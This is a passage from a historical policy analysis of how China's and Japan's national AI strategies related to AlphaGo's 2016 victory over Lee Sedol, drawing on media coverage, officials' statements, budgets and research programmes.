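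Chinese newspapers covered the Seoul match heavily, but they were more likely than American papers to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. This is evidence against the claim that AlphaGo caused a general panic in China, as Sputnik did in the United States. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Chinese officials were worried, because they could have been relaxed about the machine itself and still disliked that an American company owned it.

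Some Chinese scientists were not surprised either. After the first two games, Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University, compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which by then looked like one more step in the history of computing (Fudan Development Institute's *AlphaGo’s victory over Lee Sedol, not surprising*). Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had expected computers to win at Go eventually, though not so soon. Wang (2016) thought AlphaGo had demonstrated the power of existing machine learning methods but added no new ones. He regretted that China had not got there first. In 2015 he and the computer scientist Wu Ren had planned a contest between people and machines, hoping that a computer "in Chinese hands" would be the first to win at Go. They dropped the idea when Wu left to found a company. Of all these reactions, Wang's is the closest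 to the American mood after Sputnik in 1957, when the Soviet Union's success troubled Americans more than the technology did.

In April 2016, a month after the match, researchers from China's Academy of Military Science and Central Military Commission attended a workshop on AlphaGo and the use of AI in military command. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, told a US congressional commission that the army expected AI to change the character of warfare. It had spent years preparing for "informatized" war, fought with networks and data, and now anticipated "intelligentized" war. Go would have interested these researchers because a player, like a commander, has to weigh local fights against the position as a whole. The workshop is the clearest dated case of Chinese officials responding to AlphaGo itself, but they discussed military command rather than a national industrial plan.

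### The American reports

American policy gave the Chinese government a second reason to act. In October 2016 the Obama White House published the first of its three reports on AI. Ding describes a large rise in searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, at the same time, though the year's largest peak had come just after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul. The searches measure the public's interest, not the cabinet's, but some analysts have also found similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan, which suggests that the plan's drafters had read the reports closely.

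In the plan's opening survey of the strategic situation, the drafters warned that the major developed countries were issuing AI plans and competing for the lead, and they didn't mention Go. Scholars at Tencent and a government research institute wrote in 2017 that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national strategy. But the American reports can't explain everything, because the science ministry had asked for a strategy aimed at 2030 before the first of them appeared.

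The plan also had domestic motives. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing with Creemers, saw it as the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. Drawing on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, Meng (2023) argues in *This is China's Sputnik moment* that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar terms, even though the politics of AI varied with local interests. A story about a sudden awakening suited both investors and the state, which may be one reason it lasted.

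### An accelerant, probably

Ding calls AlphaGo's match in Seoul a turning point in China's view of AI. He also argues that the 2017 plan formalised work that companies and local governments had already begun. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. Both claims can be true if AlphaGo sped up work that was already under way.

The best evidence that AI policy sped up is AI's promotion to a national science megaproject. In July 2016 the government announced fifteen of these projects, which bring substantial funding, and AI was not one of them. Seven months later it added AI 2.0 as the sixteenth. Singer and Sheehan date the top leaders' close attention to AI to 2017, which fits this promotion better than a sudden alarm in March 2016. The academicians' proposal is the documented reason for the change. Lee Sedol's defeat, still recent that July, probably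 helped the academicians get a quick answer, as the two professors' testimony suggests. But the American reports came out during the same seven months, and we can't separate their effect from AlphaGo's by the dates alone.

China would very likely have produced a national AI plan without AlphaGo, given Internet Plus, the ambitions of its technology companies and the American example. The case that AlphaGo sped up policy is also weaker than in South Korea, where ministries changed their budgets within days. Still, AlphaGo is harder to describe as a justification for China's plan. Park Geun-hye spoke of the AlphaGo shock when she announced South Korea's funding, whereas Li Meng credited Xi and the academicians when he explained China's plan to reporters.

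### Sputnik comes back to America

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argued that China's plan should in turn be a Sputnik moment for the United States. Work wanted a response from the highest levels of government, as in 1957 (Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017)). Axios had already called the plan a declaration of "AI war".

The alarm was greater than the evidence justified. In 2018, Ding gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33 on an index of AI capability that he built from measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. He warned that the scores were only a first estimate. New America also said that reports of China overtaking the United States were unfounded. When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders found that China had fallen behind despite years of heavy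 investment.

American officials regularly used the phrase "Sputnik moment" about Chinese technology before 2025. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* lists alarms over high-speed rail (Obama in 2011), 5G networks (Senator Mark Warner in 2019) and hypersonic missiles (General Mark Milley in 2021). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that put China at the frontier of AI, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it a Sputnik moment.

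This time the shock was in the United States, but Singer and Sheehan describe a strong reaction in China as well. The leadership appeared surprised by Chinese developers' success. It invited leading AI figures to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to put AI to use faster.

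## Japan: earlier defeats at shogi, a home-grown Go program and a national AI strategy

The Japanese government completed its national AI strategy on 31 March 2017, almost four months before China published its plan. The Wuzhen match took place that May, so only the Seoul match could have influenced the Japanese strategy. Japan took Lee Sedol's defeat more calmly than South Korea did. One possible reason is that programs had already been beating Japanese professionals at shogi.

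### Shogi before Go

Shogi is the Japanese form of chess. Players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which makes the game much more complex than Western chess. In January 2012 a program beat Yonenaga Kunio, a retired champion, at the start of a series of public matches between professionals and computers. The following year an active professional lost to a program. In 2017 a Japanese program called Ponanza beat Sato Amahiko, who held the Meijin title, one of shogi's most prestigious. Sato lost on 1 April and again on 20 May, three days before Ke Jie's first game in Wuzhen.

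Sato's defeat came after the Seoul match, but the earlier defeats at shogi may have prepared Japan for it. The Yomiuri Shimbun, the country's largest newspaper, responded to the match on 16 March 2016, the same day as South Korea's JoongAng Ilbo. Its editorial, *Artificial intelligence*, recalled the defeats at chess and shogi and then listed what AI could do for Japan, such as preventing car accidents, finding cancers in scans and guiding people away from a tsunami. It gave one sentence to the fear for clerical jobs. The editors worried about industry, as the South Korean editors did, because Japanese companies had little presence in AI and only 2 to 3% of the world's research papers came from Japan. The South Korean editors had to call for a national plan, but the Yomiuri's could point to one that the cabinet had adopted in January.

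Go professionals were less calm. Iyama Yuta, Japan's best player and third in the world, called AlphaGo's first two wins "frightening", according to Lynn, a scholar of Korea at the University of British Columbia. The Yomiuri also quoted him calling AlphaGo's victory "shocking". Its editors sympathised, because people had expected Go professionals to stay ahead of computers for another ten years. Four years of defeats at shogi do not seem to have convinced Go players that computers would soon beat them too.

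Worldcrunch (2016) reported much greater alarm, writing that the Japanese government had "never been as shaken", but the article is poor evidence of what ministers thought. It has a Beijing dateline and names no official as the source of this claim. It also contains errors. It says AlphaGo studied 30 million tournaments, when the program learned from 30 million moves. It describes Toyota's billion-dollar AI investment as a joint project with a small Tokyo company, Preferred Networks, while the French embassy in Tokyo's *Etat des lieux sur l'intelligence artificielle au Japon* (2016) places the money in Toyota's own centre in Silicon Valley.

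Japan may also have reacted calmly because its population was ageing and shrinking, and voters opposed immigration. According to Worldcrunch, the labour ministry hoped that robots with AI would do the work instead of immigrants. The Yomiuri's editors had the same hope. In South Korea, by contrast, the match coincided with record youth unemployment. Lee was also a foreigner to the Japanese, and the number of Go players in Japan had been falling since *Hikaru no Go*, a popular comic about the game, ended in 2003.

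Shogi probably also helped keep the reaction calm, partly because the winning programs were Japanese. In 2018 the Government of Japan opened a magazine article about AI with Ponanza's victory and did not mention AlphaGo. Hayashi Takahiro, whose company employed Ponanza's developers, told the magazine that AI was "a partner for learning together". He had a commercial interest in saying this because he was selling a shogi app, but it would have been harder to say about a program owned by Google. It is impossible to tell from this evidence how much of the calm came from shogi and how much from the labour shortage.

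### What the researchers made of it

Matsubara Hitoshi, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, had been involved in Go and shogi matches between professionals and programs for decades. In summer 2016 he told Japan SPOTLIGHT, an economics magazine, that people were "getting rather embarrassed" by their losses. But he mostly treated AlphaGo as a lesson about resources. Anyone could read about Google's algorithms in its papers, he said, but probably no other company had the computers to run them. He said Google had used more than 100 of its best graphics processors for the match, and he wanted Japan's national institutes to share similar equipment.

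Matsubara guessed that Japan was about 30 years behind the United States in AI, but he placed it at the top of a second group that included the European countries, with South Korea and China catching up fast. He also said that Japanese companies and the government had been strengthening their AI research since 2015.

Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo, Japan's best-known advocate of deep learning, was closer to the officials. Deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, trains neural networks with many layers. Matsuo's slides for a July 2016 press briefing list his seats on panels at the economy, health and communications ministries and the Cabinet Office. The Foreign Press Center Japan's *Can Japan Win in the Field of Artificial Intelligence?* (2016) introduced the briefing by noting that people said Japan lagged behind the United States and Europe.

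Officials were using Matsuo's work before Lee lost. On 3 March 2016, six days before the first game in Seoul, an economy ministry official presented the ministry's AI policies. In *METI Measures on IoT, AI and Robots*, Sano (2016) used Matsuo's material for a chart of AI's future and told the audience that deep learning was making the technology advance in leaps. DeepMind had announced Fan Hui's defeat in January, so AlphaGo may already have had some influence, but the ministry was convinced of deep learning's importance before the Seoul match.

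Many academics remained unconvinced by deep learning even after the match. *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* (2017) is by a specialist whom the economy ministry had asked to help plan two sessions for the AI society's June 2016 symposium. It reports that, within three months of Lee's defeat, a colleague joked that nobody would attend a session with "deep learning" in its title. Google's new translation service, released that November, made a stronger impression because most Japanese AI research money went into language and translation. Researchers who had spent years analysing grammar saw a network do better by learning from examples.

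### DeepZenGo

On 1 March 2016 the Japanese internet company Dwango announced a project to rival AlphaGo by improving Zen, the strongest Japanese Go program, with deep learning. Matsuo Lab helped develop the new version, DeepZenGo. The project began a week before AlphaGo played Lee in Seoul, so it was a response to AlphaGo's earlier defeat of Fan Hui.

In November 2016 DeepZenGo lost two of three games against Cho Chikun, a 60-year-old former champion. In March 2017 it played leading professionals from Japan, China and South Korea in a four-player tournament in Osaka. It lost to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan of South Korea, then beat Iyama. That month it also lost to Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, in the final of the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. The university that ran the cup then ended it after ten years, a decision that *Deep Learning's Rise*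 connects with AlphaGo's victory.

A year after the Seoul match, the best Japanese program could beat the best Japanese player. But it was behind a Chinese program, and AlphaGo's new version, Master, had already swept the leading professionals online.

### Policy before the match

The economy ministry opened its AI research centre on 1 May 2015, ten months before Lee played AlphaGo. The centre had 348 staff by 2016, according to the French embassy.

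In January 2016 the cabinet adopted a five-year science plan centred on "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society that uses AI and data to solve social problems. It would be the fifth kind of society, after the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The plan took effect on 1 April, the same day the science ministry launched a centre for basic AI research at RIKEN, a large state research institute. Lee had lost his last game only 17 days earlier, too little time to plan and fund a research centre from scratch.

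### Abe's council and the roadmap

On 12 April, four weeks after the match ended, Prime Minister Abe Shinzo announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, without mentioning AlphaGo. He wanted research goals and a roadmap for industry by the end of the fiscal year. In his statement, which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published as *Public-Private Dialogue towards Investment for the Future* (2016), he also promised maps for self-driving cars, cheaper robots for small companies and better use of medical data. Abe thought the fourth industrial revolution had begun as a competition over online data and would continue with data from factories and other physical workplaces, where Japan was strong.

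The council first met on 18 April under Anzai Yuichiro, an AI researcher who ran a state funding agency. Its members included business leaders, two university presidents and the heads of five state research and funding bodies. On the day of Abe's statement, the science minister also announced a committee on the ethical, legal and social effects of AI. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that Japan would propose common international rules for AI research, as more people were calling for safeguards against programs that ran out of control and harmed humans.

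In June the cabinet approved a growth strategy with a more urgent tone. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Japan Revitalization Strategy 2016* warned that Japan could become a subcontractor to foreign platforms and would not get another chance if it missed this one. The measures the Cabinet Office set out included a target of 30 trillion yen in added value from the fourth industrial revolution by 2020. Neither the overview nor the main AI measures mention AlphaGo. The closest reference is a remark that people all over the world were arguing about whether AI would surpass humans. That could allude to the match in Seoul, but it also closely resembles the title of a book Matsuo had published in 2015.

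The council finished its *Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy* (2017) on 31 March 2017, the last day of the fiscal year and so exactly on Abe's deadline. It chose productivity, health care and mobility as priorities, with information security supporting all three. The roadmap divides progress into phases:

| Phase | Approximate dates | Expected use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To 2020 | Separate uses within each field, such as predicting when factory machines will fail |
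| 2 | 2020 to between 2025 and 2030 | General use of AI and data across fields |
| 3 | After that | Fields joined into a single system of services |

One goal was to end accidents caused by human error in transport by 2030. The council cautioned that its dates were for when the goals would be technically possible, and that laws and public acceptance might take longer.

The strategy never mentions AlphaGo or Go. It attributes the progress of AI to machine learning, large collections of data, faster networks and smartphones, and names American internet companies as the leaders. The council admitted that neither the government nor companies had invested enough in research, and that Japan published fewer AI papers than the United States and China. Japan was already short of about 15,000 specialists in AI, data and connected devices, and the government expected the shortage to reach nearly 48,000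 by 2020. Eleven leading universities produced an estimated 864 master's and 155 doctoral graduates in AI a year.

Anzai gave the same account in a lecture on 22 May 2017, the day before the Wuzhen match began. The slides trace the council to Abe's instruction and give no earlier origin.

### Budgets and the Fifth Generation

The French embassy put the government's AI spending for 2016 at 27 billion yen, or about €220 million:

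| Ministry | Recipient | 2016 budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI research centre | 19.5 |
| Science | Research projects at other institutions | 4.0 |
| Communications | AI research group | 2.2 |
| Science | RIKEN centre | 1.45 |

This was roughly twice what South Korea had budgeted for AI that year, before Park Geun-hye promised more. But the embassy also gives 19.5 billion yen as the price of a supercomputer that the economy ministry's centre was to acquire in 2017. This is probably the same money, and if so, a single machine accounted for more than two-thirds of the total. Matsubara had asked for this kind of equipment after watching AlphaGo, though the embassy does not connect the purchase with the match.

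Critics in Japan thought the sums were far too small. Nakamura Ichiya, a former official who had worked on an earlier AI project, cited newspaper reports that the science ministry's programme with more than 20 companies would need 10 billion yen, rising to 100 billion over ten years. Nakamura pointed out that Google and Apple invested such amounts every year, and asked how Japan could compete with "a piddling amount of taxes".

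He also brought up the Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry had started in the 1980s to build computers that could reason. It cost 50 billion yen over ten years, and Nakamura called it a failure. Matsubara also said that the AI boom of those years had ended in disappointment. On these figures, the 2016 budget was more than five times the project's average annual spending, before adjusting for inflation, but Japan was now competing with companies that had far larger budgets.

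Nakamura thought the new effort might still go better. The trade ministry and his own posts ministry had worked against each other in the 1980s, whereas three ministries' institutes were now supposed to cooperate. He also liked the choice of a 41-year-old, Sugiyama Masashi, to direct the RIKEN centre. But in *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council conceded that Japan had fallen behind as American and Chinese companies fought for the lead.

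### Little sign of an AlphaGo effect

AlphaGo did not cause Japan's AI policy. The economy ministry's centre and Society 5.0 both came before the Seoul match, and the science ministry must have planned the RIKEN centre before it too. There is also little sign that the government used AlphaGo to justify the policy. Abe did not cite the match in April 2016, when it was still fresh in people's minds, and neither did his council a year later.

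AlphaGo might still have sped up some of the government's plans, most plausibly the creation of the Strategy Council. The French embassy thought the three ministries had moved with "astonishing speed", but did not attribute this to AlphaGo. Abe announced the council at the fifth meeting of an existing series with business leaders. He asked it to draw up research goals and a roadmap, and wanted it to work across the usual divisions within the government, which Nakamura remembered from the 1980s.

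The case rests on a gap of four weeks. It would be much stronger if an internal paper showed that officials added the council to Abe's plans after Lee's defeat. Nothing in the Japanese record compares with South Korea's sudden budget increases or China's late addition of AI to its megaprojects.
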